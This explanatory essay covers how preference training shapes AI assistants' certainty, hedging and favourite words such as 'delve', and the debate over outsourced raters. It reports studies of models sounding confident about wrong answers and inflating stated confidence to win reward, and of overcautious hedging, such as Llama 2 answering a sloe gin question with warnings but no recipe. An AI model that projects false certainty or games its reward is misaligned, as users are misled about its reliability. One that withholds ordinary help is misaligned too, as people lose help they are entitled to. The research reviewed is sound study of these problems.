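Raters can judge how certain an answer sounds as quickly as they can judge its length. An assistant asked for the capital of Mauritania could reply "It's Nouakchott", "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" or "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott". *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), which uses this example, calls phrases like "I'm 100% certain" strengtheners and phrases like "I'm not sure" weakeners. An answer with neither is a plain statement.

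Tone is separate from correctness, since an assistant can give a wrong answer in any tone. It is also separate from flattery and sycophancy, since an assistant can contradict a user confidently or agree hesitantly. Experiments isolate tone by changing a few words but not the claims. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), for example, randomly assigned a tone to each explanation, whether or not it contained an error. Hedged versions used words like "might" and "perhaps", and confident ones used "definitely" or "it is evident that".

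### The errors that raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects raters' ability to spot mistakes. They had five models summarize news articles, describe products and explain how to do things, and added hidden instructions to the prompts. These instructions told the model to sound cautious and uncertain, to sound authoritative, to use simple language or to use complex language. One group of raters scored the answers for quality, a second marked errors, and a third scored assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which the raters and the researchers each found a factual error.

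| Hidden instruction | Raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers. The researchers found about eleven times as many errors as the raters did in those answers, but fewer than twice as many in the cautious ones. Raters had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they may have felt less need to when an answer sounded confident. Complex language had no comparable effect on the errors they reported.

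The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each instruction, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. They also acknowledge that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased, and they noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Even so, the raters' figures contain no evidence that the raters noticed how many mistakes were in the authoritative answers.

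Raters can't mark an answer down for an error they miss. Scores for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and his co-authors point out that raters may also perceive good answers as more assertive. On average, authoritative answers scored only slightly higher than ordinary ones, while cautious answers scored lowest. Some of the cautious answers deserved their low scores. The instruction to sound uncertain raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and when asked how to make sloe gin, Cohere's Command model replied that it didn't know much about it and explained how to make regular gin instead. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an assertive tone makes errors harder for raters to notice than that raters prefer the tone.

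### Raters penalize doubt

Zhou's group looked for that preference in four datasets that developers had used to train a reward model, including WebGPT and Anthropic's conversations, and found that raters penalized doubt but did not reward emphatic certainty. The group had expected raters to favour strengtheners, but these appeared in 2.72% of preferred answers and 2.95% of rejected ones. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of preferred answers and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain text 9% more often than text with strengtheners, and chose text with weakeners 9% less often than plain text.

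Plain statements already sound confident, however, so an assistant that stops hedging will sound more certain even if it doesn't add words like "definitely". In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and the opening words of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's". The participants then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on replies with strengtheners, but they relied on replies with weakeners only about 10% of the time.

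The preference in the data is slight. Based on the shares above, answers with weakeners won about 47% of their comparisons, or somewhat less if some pairs had weakeners on both sides. A reward model that matched this exactly would score them about 0.12 points lower. By the same calculation as for lists, training at β = 0.1 would then cut the share of answers with weakeners from 10% to about 3%.

Hedged answers lost slightly more often in the study, but it doesn't show that hedging was the reason. The counts don't control for correctness, so some raters may have rejected a hedged answer because it was wrong or vague. One of the four datasets also seems, from its name, to be synthetic.

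### What the reward models learned

The reward model that OpenAssistant trained on these datasets had a much stronger preference. Zhou's group gave it questions about capital cities with replies based on 30 common phrases. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain statements and weakeners implies that raters would choose the plain statement more than 99% of the time. The short test replies were unlike most answers in the data, so they allow only a rough comparison with the raters' choices, but Singhal and colleagues found a similar exaggeration for length.

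*One Bias After Another* tested the same reward model and four newer ones, this time keeping the answer fixed and changing only its opening words. The hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", and the direct version began "The answer is". The researchers argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank the possibilities as follows:

correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

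All five reward models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Hedging a correct answer also lowered their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. The newer models had largely lost the earlier preference for wordy maths solutions but still favoured direct answers.

A correction similar to *BIASREDUCER* removed the difference between hedged and direct answers from each model's score. Afterwards, the reward models scored direct answers higher on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers higher on those they got wrong. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

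Model judges have a similar bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most judges marked answers down for expressing any level of certainty, and marked them down more for expressing doubt. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three newer judges preferred answers that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes over ones that embraced uncertainty, while people tended to prefer the reverse. This difference involves more than tone, but it suggests that some preferences for certainty may not come from people.

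### A number for confidence

An assistant can also state its confidence as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to answers from RewardBench, then used reward models to score each answer with a high number (7 to 10) and a low one (0 to 3). The models they tested consistently gave the same answer a higher score when it had the high number, for both preferred and rejected answers. When the researchers gave the better answer a low number and the worse answer a high one, the models scored the worse answer higher much more often.

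The reward models have this preference, but raters may not have caused it directly. Preference datasets rarely include confidence scores, so raters had little chance to choose between responses with different scores. The reward models may have extended a general preference for text that sounds certain, or they may have treated a 9 as a better mark than a 2.

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. In the first, they fine-tune the reward model on pairs that differ only in the stated number, so that it prefers high confidence on answers that raters had preferred and low confidence on answers that they had rejected. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during PPO:

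corrected reward = r + 2 · (r − average) · (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence line, "average" is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 2. If r is 3, the final reward is 3.8 when the model states a confidence of 0.9 and 2.2 when it states 0.1. If r is 1, the final reward is 0.2 at a confidence of 0.9 and 1.8 at 0.1.

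Both methods treat the higher-rated answer as the correct one. If raters overlook mistakes in confident answers, the corrections will teach the model to state high confidence in some of those mistakes. Labels from people who have checked the facts would avoid this, but the researchers designed their methods to work without such labels.

### What training changed

Zhou's group compared three models from the GPT-3 family: a base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning and a version with RLHF. When asked to express certainty or doubt, the first two used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, and the RLHF version did the reverse. The base and chat versions of Llama 2 differed in the same way. In the GPT-3 family, the confident tone appeared only in the RLHF version, which suggests that pretraining and example answers did not cause it. The comparison is limited because the researchers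 did not train the models themselves, and OpenAI's versions may have differed in other ways.

Hosking and colleagues offer weaker evidence. Among answers rated equal in quality, those from Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than those from Cohere's Command 52B. The researchers infer that training on raters' scores may increase assertiveness more than quality. But the models came from different companies and had different training data, and the researchers call the finding preliminary.

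Leng and colleagues ran the training themselves. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B on multiple-choice common-sense questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across answers grouped by confidence. The last column is the sum of accuracy and calibration error. This equals the average stated confidence if the model is overconfident at every level, and is an upper limit on it otherwise.

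| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 20.8 points | 92.6% |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 17.3 points | 93.7% |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 77.5% | 22.2 points | 99.7% |
| Corrected reward model | 77.1% | 12.1 points | 89.1% |
| Corrected PPO score | 77.0% | 4.6 points | 81.6% |

The fine-tuned Llama model was already very confident before preference training, so raters' preferences can't explain all of its overconfidence. Ordinary PPO barely changed the model's confidence, and its calibration error fell because accuracy rose more than confidence did. The paper reports that PPO made calibration worse, but this model's error fell in nine of twelve comparisons.

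The third row shows a much clearer effect of the reward. Some training prompts there asked for a confidence score, which the uncorrected reward model could then reward. Implied confidence rose to nearly 100%, and the stated score almost stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The corrections mostly lowered the model's confidence overall, bringing it closer to its accuracy. On this test, the score still distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than it had after fine-tuning.

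### Assistants that hedge too much

Preference training can also encourage hedging. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to reward epistemic humility. In one of their examples, a user asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed the relevant factors, and only then suggested that the pumpkin might break. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. They chose the example to illustrate excessive hedging and did not measure how common it was.

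InstructGPT's hedging is compatible with the confident language that Zhou's group found in an RLHF model from the same family, because the two results concern different kinds of hedge. InstructGPT's hedges were statements that the question had no clear answer, while Zhou's group counted words expressing confidence in answers to multiple-choice questions. An assistant can hedge on easy open questions and still give wrong facts without any sign of doubt.

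Instructions in the prompt also affect how confidently a model answers. When Ouyang's group told their models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the RLHF models tended to give truthful but uninformative answers more than the base model did. In Hosking's study, Llama 2's standard prompt told it to avoid harmful content, and it answered the sloe gin question with warnings about toxic ingredients and local laws but no recipe. When given the hidden instruction to sound authoritative, it began a recipe.

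Sometimes a model hedges because the scoring makes it safer. A caption that says an animal is "possibly a dog" is harder to mark as wrong than one that says it is a dog. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models that describe images, therefore reduces the reward when a caption has too many uncertain phrases:

adjusted reward = reward · exp(−0.1 · excess hedges)

One excess hedge reduces the reward by about 10%, and five reduce it by about 39%. Longer captions can contain more uncertain phrases before the penalty applies, because the researchers wanted to discourage systematic hedging but allow occasional doubt.

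### Does a hedge tell the reader anything?

If an assistant adds "I think" to every sentence, the phrase is padding, and raters are right to mark it down. But a penalty on all hedges also removes the ones that would warn a reader about a mistake. Zhou's group tested the effects of needless hedging and false certainty in a game where people earned points by relying on an AI system when it was right and lost points by relying on it when it was wrong. When the system hedged only its wrong answers, players made the correct decision 97% of the time. In a second version, five early answers sounded certain but were wrong. Players averaged 76% in the early rounds and only 86% later, after the system's tone had become accurate. In a third, five early answers were correct but hedged. Players averaged 66% at first but recovered to 98%. In this small experiment, with 25 people per version, needless hedging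 lowered early scores more, but the effect of false certainty lasted longer.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) also found that the value of hedging depends on how accurately it marks errors. When researchers added hedges to exactly the turns where an AI system was wrong, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns changed little. When the hedges instead followed the model's own uncertainty, about three in ten were on correct turns, and acceptance of those correct turns fell from 87% to 49%. Overall, these less accurate hedges made no statistically significant difference.

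Current assistants' hedges are only moderately informative. Zhou's group reported that in 2023, nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic expressed certainty or doubt unprompted in only 5% of answers. When the models expressed certainty, 47% of the answers were wrong. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) told 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to mark uncertainty, so their results don't show how often newer models hedge by default.

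Liu and Cohan asked each question several times and measured the model's confidence in a sentence, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of new answers that didn't contradict it. They averaged this confidence for each phrase, such as "I think" or "it is likely". Someone who had learned what GPT-5's phrases meant on one set of questions would misjudge its confidence by an average of 0.11 on similar questions and 0.26 on a different set. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the errors were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases all stood for nearly the same level of confidence.

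Most models ranked their phrases from least to most confident in a fairly consistent order across tasks. Much of that consistency came from unhedged sentences, which Liu and Cohan included in the ranking. When they left these out, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. With these two models, a reader can learn more from whether a sentence is hedged than from the choice between "probably" and "perhaps".

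## Words that become more frequent after preference training

Raters can see length, formatting and tone at a glance, but the choice of one verb over another makes much less difference between two answers. Assistants still have favourite words, and scientific writing shows them most clearly. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) studied "excess vocabulary", words that appear more often than their past use would predict, in biomedical abstracts in PubMed. "Delve", "underscore" and "intricate" suddenly became more common after ChatGPT's release. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, notes that Kobak's group found a stronger effect among authors at universities in non-English-speaking countries, who may get more help with their English from assistants.

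The frequency of very common words has changed too. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested seem to avoid "the" and "of", and that both words have become rarer in academic abstracts. Raters probably never objected to "the". A change in how the models build sentences is a more plausible cause, and it could also explain some of the favourite words. A model that often ends sentences by remarking on a finding's importance will use verbs such as "underscoring".

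### Twenty-one unexplained words

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) used 26.7 million PubMed abstracts to compare each word's frequency in 2020 with its frequency in the first months of 2024. About 7,300 words had become significantly more common, some for obvious reasons, such as "omicron". They went through the words with the largest increases, removing those they could explain, until they had 50 unexplained words.

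A word can become more common for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. "Mash", for example, became ten times as common, but ChatGPT is not known to overuse it. The researchers therefore had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and then write new abstracts from its summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals. These "focal words" include "delves", "underscores", "surpasses" and "emphasizing". Almost all of them were already becoming more common before ChatGPT appeared, so it seems to have sped up an existing trend.

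### Possible causes

Juzek and Ward list several possible causes of the increase, which could act together. The words might come from the pretraining text or the example conversations used in supervised fine-tuning. They might result from the model's architecture, or from an algorithm such as the one that splits text into tokens. A request for scientific writing might bring out words that the model associates with science. Finally, raters might have preferred answers that contained them.

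The researchers tested the first possibility by counting the focal words in research preprints, news and Wikipedia. The words were far more common in ChatGPT's writing than in any of these sources. Pretraining text is therefore an unlikely cause, but it can't be ruled out because OpenAI has not disclosed what ChatGPT was trained on. The comparison does not test supervised fine-tuning, because none of these collections resembles the example conversations used at that stage.

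The researchers then compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, which share an architecture. Meta trained the chat version further with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. They gave both versions the 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewritten ones, and measured per-word entropy, which they treat as a sign of how much a text surprises the model:

| Model | Human abstracts | ChatGPT's abstracts |
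|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 1.616 | 1.633 |
| Llama 2 chat | 1.051 | 0.886 |

The two kinds of abstract were about equally predictable to the base model, but the chat model's entropy was 16% lower on ChatGPT's abstracts. Something Meta did after pretraining, rather than the architecture, had therefore brought Llama closer to ChatGPT's way of writing.

This is only indirect evidence about words. ChatGPT's abstracts also differ from human ones in sentence structure and organization, and those differences may explain the result instead. Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, not how likely it is to choose a particular word such as "delve". The comparison also can't separate the effects of RLHF from those of supervised fine-tuning, because the chat model had been through both.

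### Abstracts that open with "delve"

To test raters' preferences directly, Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India through Prolific, a website for online studies. ChatGPT-3.5 had rewritten short PubMed abstracts twice, once with at least three focal words and once with none. Participants saw the two versions side by side and chose the one they preferred. In the control pairs, neither version had focal words.

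While preparing the pairs, the researchers noticed that ChatGPT tended to put "delve" in the first sentence, as in "This article delves into". They limited such abstracts to 15 of the 30 test pairs and analysed the two halves separately. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants chose the version without focal words about 58% of the time, significantly more often than chance. In the other pairs, they chose the version with focal words about 52% of the time, which was far from significant.

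The experiment was too small to detect the kind of preference that might matter. Detecting a 52% preference takes about 2,400 ratings of the test pairs, and the researchers had only 607 after exclusions. They also doubted their own materials, because telling ChatGPT to use "surpasses" in an abstract where the word doesn't fit will make the abstract worse, even if raters like the word.

The result for "delve" doesn't rule out a role for raters either. By 2024 people were already mocking the word online as a sign of AI writing, and the researchers suspect that some participants recognized it. The raters who compared answers for the first version of ChatGPT had no such reason to avoid the word, so the experiment can't show what they thought of it.

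### Llama before and after

In their second study, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for overused words by comparing two versions of the same model. They used Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta released both as a base model and as an "Instruct" version. Preference training for the Llama 3 family used DPO. Both versions received the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 and continued them, producing more than two million words each. These are some of the largest increases, with frequencies per million words:

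| Word | Base | Instruct | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 84-fold |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 49-fold |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 | 33-fold |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 | 32-fold |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 | 29-fold |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 27-fold |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 | 17-fold |

The exact multiples are unreliable for the rarest words. A rate of 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in the base model's entire output, so a few more uses of "nuanced" there would have made the 84-fold increase much smaller. The figure for "underscore" is more reliable because the word went from roughly ten occurrences to 275. "Radar" is on the list because several of the abstracts were about radar and only the Instruct version stayed on the subject.

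Instruct used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and 813 of them were also significantly more common in its continuations than in the second halves that the human authors had written. The researchers also collected 32 words that earlier papers had identified as typical of AI writing, and 28 of them were among the 814.

The comparison still doesn't isolate preference training, because Meta also gave the Instruct version supervised fine-tuning, tool-use training and safety training. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these is known to cause lexical overuse, which leaves preference training as the most plausible source. But a lack of evidence is a weak reason to dismiss supervised fine-tuning, since developers often fine-tune on answers written by other assistants, and those answers may already contain the favourite words.

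### Choosing between two versions of an abstract

The second experiment avoided forcing words into the text. For each of 50 PubMed abstracts, GPT-4o reduced the content to a line of keywords, and Llama Instruct wrote 500 new abstracts from it. Juzek and Ward then scored every word by how much more often Instruct used it than the base model:

score(w) = (Instruct rate − base rate) / base rate × 100 / 1000

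A word's score is its percentage increase in frequency divided by a thousand, and an abstract's score is the sum over all its words. "Underscore" scores 2.8, while "of", which became 2% more common, scores 0.002. For each set of keywords, the researchers paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest-scoring one. From the pairs that matched in length, they kept the 30 with the widest score gaps. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 points and 105 words, and the low-scoring ones averaged 1.7 points and 104 words.

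They also discarded every abstract that contained one of the 21 most notorious AI words, including "delve", "realm" and "groundbreaking". This kept participants from recognizing the words, but it means that the experiment provides no evidence about "delve". *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) nevertheless credits Juzek and Ward with the conclusion that preference training is the most likely origin of words such as "delve". Participants in their first study disliked abstracts that opened with the word.

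Technology companies often hire raters in the Global South, so the researchers recruited 400 people from countries there where English is an official or widely used language. About 90% were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. The researchers excluded 187 people, mostly for failing hidden attention checks, such as an instruction in the middle of an abstract to click the left button. The remaining participants gave 4,039 ratings, about 135 for each pair, and chose the high-scoring abstract 52.4% of the time.

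Excluding inattentive participants is normal practice, but here it may have removed the behaviour of interest. Juzek and Ward suggest, as one explanation, that hurried raters skim unfamiliar text and take certain words as a sign of quality. If so, the participants who rushed or failed the attention checks may have been the most like raters at work. Comparing their choices with everyone else's would show whether haste strengthens the preference.

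### Is 52.4% more than chance?

The main analysis was a chi-square test, which estimates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven. Juzek and Ward report a value of 9.4, which corresponds to a probability below 1%, and conclude that participants "systematically and significantly" preferred the abstracts with more of the words.

That test treats the 4,039 ratings as independent evidence, although they came from 213 people judging the same 30 pairs. If one high-scoring abstract happened to end with a clearer conclusion than its partner, all 135 or so people who rated that pair would see the same advantage, and the test would count it 135 times as evidence about vocabulary.

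The researchers also fitted a mixed model, a regression that allows for differences between pairs and between participants. It estimated the preference at 0.524, with a z value of 33.2. A z value gives the distance between an estimate and some reference value, measured in standard errors. Here the reference value was zero, which would mean that nobody ever chose the high-scoring abstract. The hypothesis that matters is an even split, or 0.5. The paper does not report that comparison, but its figures are enough to calculate it:

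standard error = 0.524 / 33.2 ≈ 0.016

z against an even split = (0.524 − 0.5) / 0.016 ≈ 1.5

A z value of 1.5 is below the usual threshold of 1.96. If there were no preference, a result at least this far from 50% would occur about 13% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 55.5%.

The variation between pairs leads to the same conclusion. Its variance was 0.006 in the mixed model, so the preference typically differed from one pair to another by about eight percentage points, over three times the overall effect. With only 30 pairs, this variation alone gives a standard error of about 0.014 and a z value of 1.7.

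So the experiment does not establish that people prefer these words. The participants chose the high-scoring abstracts slightly more often in these 30 pairs, but another 30 could easily have produced an even split. The best estimate of the true preference is still 52.4%, though 54% or 55% would also fit the data. More ratings of the same pairs would help little. A better experiment would use several hundred pairs, each rated by a few people.

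The result for "nuanced" does not fit the hypothesis. The word had the largest increase of any, but when the high-scoring abstract in a pair contained it, participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time. In the remaining pairs, they chose the high-scoring abstract 54.5% of the time, which would probably pass the stricter test. The researchers suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out to participants, as "delve" apparently had. But they noticed this split only after collecting the data, and the averages imply that only about eight pairs contained the word, so neither figure is strong evidence.

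Even a real preference might have nothing to do with vocabulary, because Llama wrote the two abstracts in each pair separately and they could differ in sentence structure or specificity. The researchers looked for such differences and found no clear pattern, but acknowledge that some may remain. Replacing "underscore" with "show" in an otherwise identical abstract would be a cleaner test. The preference also seems too small to explain the changes in word use. By the calculation used earlier for lists, 52.4% would raise the odds by a factor of about 2.6 at β = 0.1, far less than the 29-fold increase in "underscore".

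### Which training stage adds the words?

Some developers now release a copy of their model after each stage of training, so researchers can separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of DPO. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) used such copies to study a favourite phrase of assistants writing in Mandarin, *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"). The phrase is useful for correcting a mistake. If a user has upgraded a computer's processor and it is still slow, an assistant may reasonably reply that the problem is not the processor but the disk. Assistants also use the phrase to reject ideas that nobody had suggested. Five commercial models used it between 2.5 and 9.2 times as densely as people did, and just over half of the uses examined were correct but unnecessary.

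The researchers gave the same 1,061 prompts to versions of models from five families. In all five, the phrase was more common after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model. For two of them, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, they could also test a version made after DPO, which used the phrase even more often. This second increase fits the preference data, where the phrase appeared more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, by 14.7% for Tülu 3 and 26.5% for OLMo 2.

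If favourite words behave like this phrase, the difference between Llama's base and Instruct versions combines the effects of two training stages, and Juzek and Ward were wrong to set supervised fine-tuning aside. But the increases in the open models were small in absolute terms. Per 10,000 characters, ten of the twelve copies used the phrase less than half as often as a typical commercial model does at its lowest rate, and most stayed below the human rate of 0.94. The training stages made the phrase more common without reproducing the overuse that readers complain about. Peng and colleagues also stress that they only observed existing models, so they can't say what caused either increase.

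The increase after DPO is also weak evidence about human raters. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers' report on the model, its DPO stage used synthetic preferences, produced by expanding the UltraFeedback method, in which a model judges the answers. Automated judges tend to favour the phrase. Peng and colleagues replaced it with "Y, not X" in a set of answers and kept the pairs that another model had rated equal in quality. Excluding ties, three of five reward models chose the original wording in 73% to 78% of comparisons. A fourth had a weaker preference for it, and the fifth preferred the rewritten version.

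### Favourite words in base models

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) disputes that later training is responsible at all. Mahapatra compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 24 features, including headings, semicolons and the phrase "delve into". He divided each feature's frequency in the model's output by its frequency in human text, then averaged the 24 ratios. The average did not differ significantly between the base and tuned versions of any model, and he concludes that preference training does not make the style worse.

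The averages are a poor basis for this conclusion. For the small model OLMo-1B, the average rose from 8 to 105 times the human rate, yet the test found no significant difference. Headings alone, at about 2,100 times the human rate, account for 87 of the 105. When one feature varies that much, a test on the average is unlikely to detect changes in the others.

In his figures, "delve into" was most common in a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, where it appeared 178 times as often as in the human text. No feature in the Instruct version exceeded 87 times the human rate, so further training must have at least halved the use of "delve into". This is a single phrase in 1,000 outputs, but if raters had introduced it, one would expect further training to have made it more common.

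The base model may have learned "delve into" from earlier assistants. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, as the last one in its comparison whose training data did not include text generated by earlier language models. A base model trained after ChatGPT's release can learn the phrase from web pages containing ChatGPT's text. Raters could therefore have caused the original habit even though later base models show it before preference training. For the same reason, recent base models are unreliable evidence of how a model would write without preference training.

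Comparisons between companies also suggest more than one cause. Juzek had GPT-4.1-mini continue 100,000 English news sentences and compared the first 12 words of each continuation with the journalists' own. "Emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the human ones. The ranking of overused words for Anthropic's Claude Haiku was similar to GPT-4.1-mini's (a correlation of 0.85), but the ranking for Google's Gemini was much less similar (0.46). If the words came from tastes shared by raters everywhere, the rankings should be closer. Companies may hire different raters, give them different instructions or fine-tune on different examples, and this comparison can't distinguish between these possibilities.

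Juzek found that models also overuse verbs meaning "emphasize" in 24 of the 34 languages he tested. Raters in so many languages are unlikely to have developed the same taste independently. He suggests that models may learn the preference mainly from English data and feedback, then apply it to words with similar meanings in other languages.

The materials for a better test already exist. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public copies of OLMo 2 at four sizes, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, each as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. Researchers could have every copy continue the same PubMed abstracts and see at which stage "underscore" becomes common. To find out whether human choices are responsible, they would also need to run the DPO stage twice on pairs of answers that people had judged, once with the original answers and once with "underscore" replaced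 by a plainer verb throughout.

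## The dispute over "delve" and the dialects of outsourced raters

The best-known explanation for "delve" concerns where ChatGPT's raters came from, and it grew out of an argument on social media. In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote on X that a cold email he had received about a new project contained the word "delve", which he took as a sign that ChatGPT had written it. According to TheCable (2024), a Nigerian news site, he also argued that people use certain words only when they are writing "and want to sound clever". The post drew more than 17 million views, and many Nigerians replied that the word was ordinary where they lived. One called it "normal regular parlance in Nigeria and many places". Another remembered school principals who constantly said "gallivant" and "perambulate".

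About a week later, Alex Hern proposed an explanation in the Guardian. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) quotes the main passage. Hern wrote that "delve" is much more common in business English in Nigeria than in England or the United States. He said the workers who trained the systems "provided examples of input and output" in that language, and the result was "an AI system that writes slightly like an African". In *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) called this "a pretty solid theory".

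The two of them described different mechanisms. Hern's workers wrote example answers, which belong to supervised fine-tuning, while Willison's compared answers and voted for the best. *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?*, an article that the blogger ayjay quotes, describes a version without any workers, in which models learn Nigerian usage from the internet. Only the first two would make "delve" a product of raters, and for either to hold, four things have to be true:

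1. Nigerians, or people with similar English, wrote or compared answers for ChatGPT.
2. "Delve" is more common in their English than in other varieties.
3. They used the word in their examples, or chose answers that contained it more often than other raters would have.
4. Training turned this into a habit.

### Who the raters were

OpenAI published some details of InstructGPT's raters, whom it hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The voluntary survey that asked about pay also asked about nationality. The percentages match 18 answers, none of them from Nigerians or Kenyans. Four respondents were Filipino, four were Bangladeshi, three were American, and there was one each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe.

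About 40 people worked on the project, so the survey may have missed any Nigerians among them. If four of the 40 had been Nigerian, a random sample of 18 would have included none of them about 8% of the time. With two Nigerians, the chance rises to 30%. The survey therefore makes a large Nigerian share unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

OpenAI also selected raters partly by how well their rankings agreed with its researchers' own, with 75% agreement as a rough minimum. This made OpenAI less likely to hire raters whose taste differed sharply from the researchers', but someone with a mild preference for formal words could easily have passed.

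ChatGPT came later, and its workforce may have been different. Juzek and Ward list the identity of the human evaluators among the facts that developers keep secret. Kenyans did work on ChatGPT, but the work that journalists have documented was labelling harmful text. Perrigo's (2023) TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that OpenAI used outsourced workers in Kenya to make ChatGPT less toxic, and that it planned to train a detector on labelled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, then use it to filter ChatGPT's output. MobileSyrup adds that OpenAI began sending text to the outsourcing company Sama in November 2021, and that OpenAI confirmed the Kenyan workers' part in the detector but doesn't name its outsourcing partners. Labelling a passage as violent doesn't involve writing an answer or choosing between two, so this work could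 hardly have taught ChatGPT to say "delve".

Remotasks, Scale AI's platform for online piecework, is a more plausible route. It had workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan until March 2024, when the company cut off all three countries, according to the journalist Jon Gold. Some of the work, such as labelling laser scans from cars, did not involve language. Musau (2024) reports in *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* that the work in Kenya also included copywriting and AI model training. One person could do several kinds of work. Okinyi (2024) writes in *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* that he worked in Nairobi both for Remotasks and as a content moderator and data labeller for Sama.

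So OpenAI had used a supplier with African workers, and some of those workers did writing or model training. None of these accounts shows a Nigerian writing or comparing answers for ChatGPT. Rohit Aggarwal, a professor at the University of Utah, nevertheless told his LinkedIn followers that a "large pool of Nigerian annotators" had refined ChatGPT. Ugwuanyi quotes the post, which Aggarwal ends by telling readers that they now know where words like "delve" came from.

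### Is "delve" a Nigerian word?

Linguists check whether a word is regional by counting it in corpora, large collections of text sorted by country. Three such checks give different answers. One is in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026), which also looks for Nigerian English in two of Meta's models.

| Check | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Juzek and Ward | International Corpus of English, about a million words for most varieties | None of the 21 focal words is especially common in any variety |
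| Chooi | About 400,000 words of written Nigerian English and 7 million of American English | "Delve" about four times as common in the Nigerian text |
| Ugwuanyi | Online news since 2010 | "Delve into" most common in several Asian Englishes, such as those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India; Nigeria and Ghana not at the top |

A million-word corpus is small for measuring how often a rare word is used. In Chooi's American sample, "delve" appears about three times per million words. If a million-word corpus of another variety contained it six times, the true rate might be double the American one, but even at the American rate, about one such corpus in twelve would contain it six or more times by chance. Juzek and Ward counted "delve", "delves", "delved" and "delving" separately, which makes each count smaller. Their check would probably have revealed a very large regional difference but not a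 moderate one.

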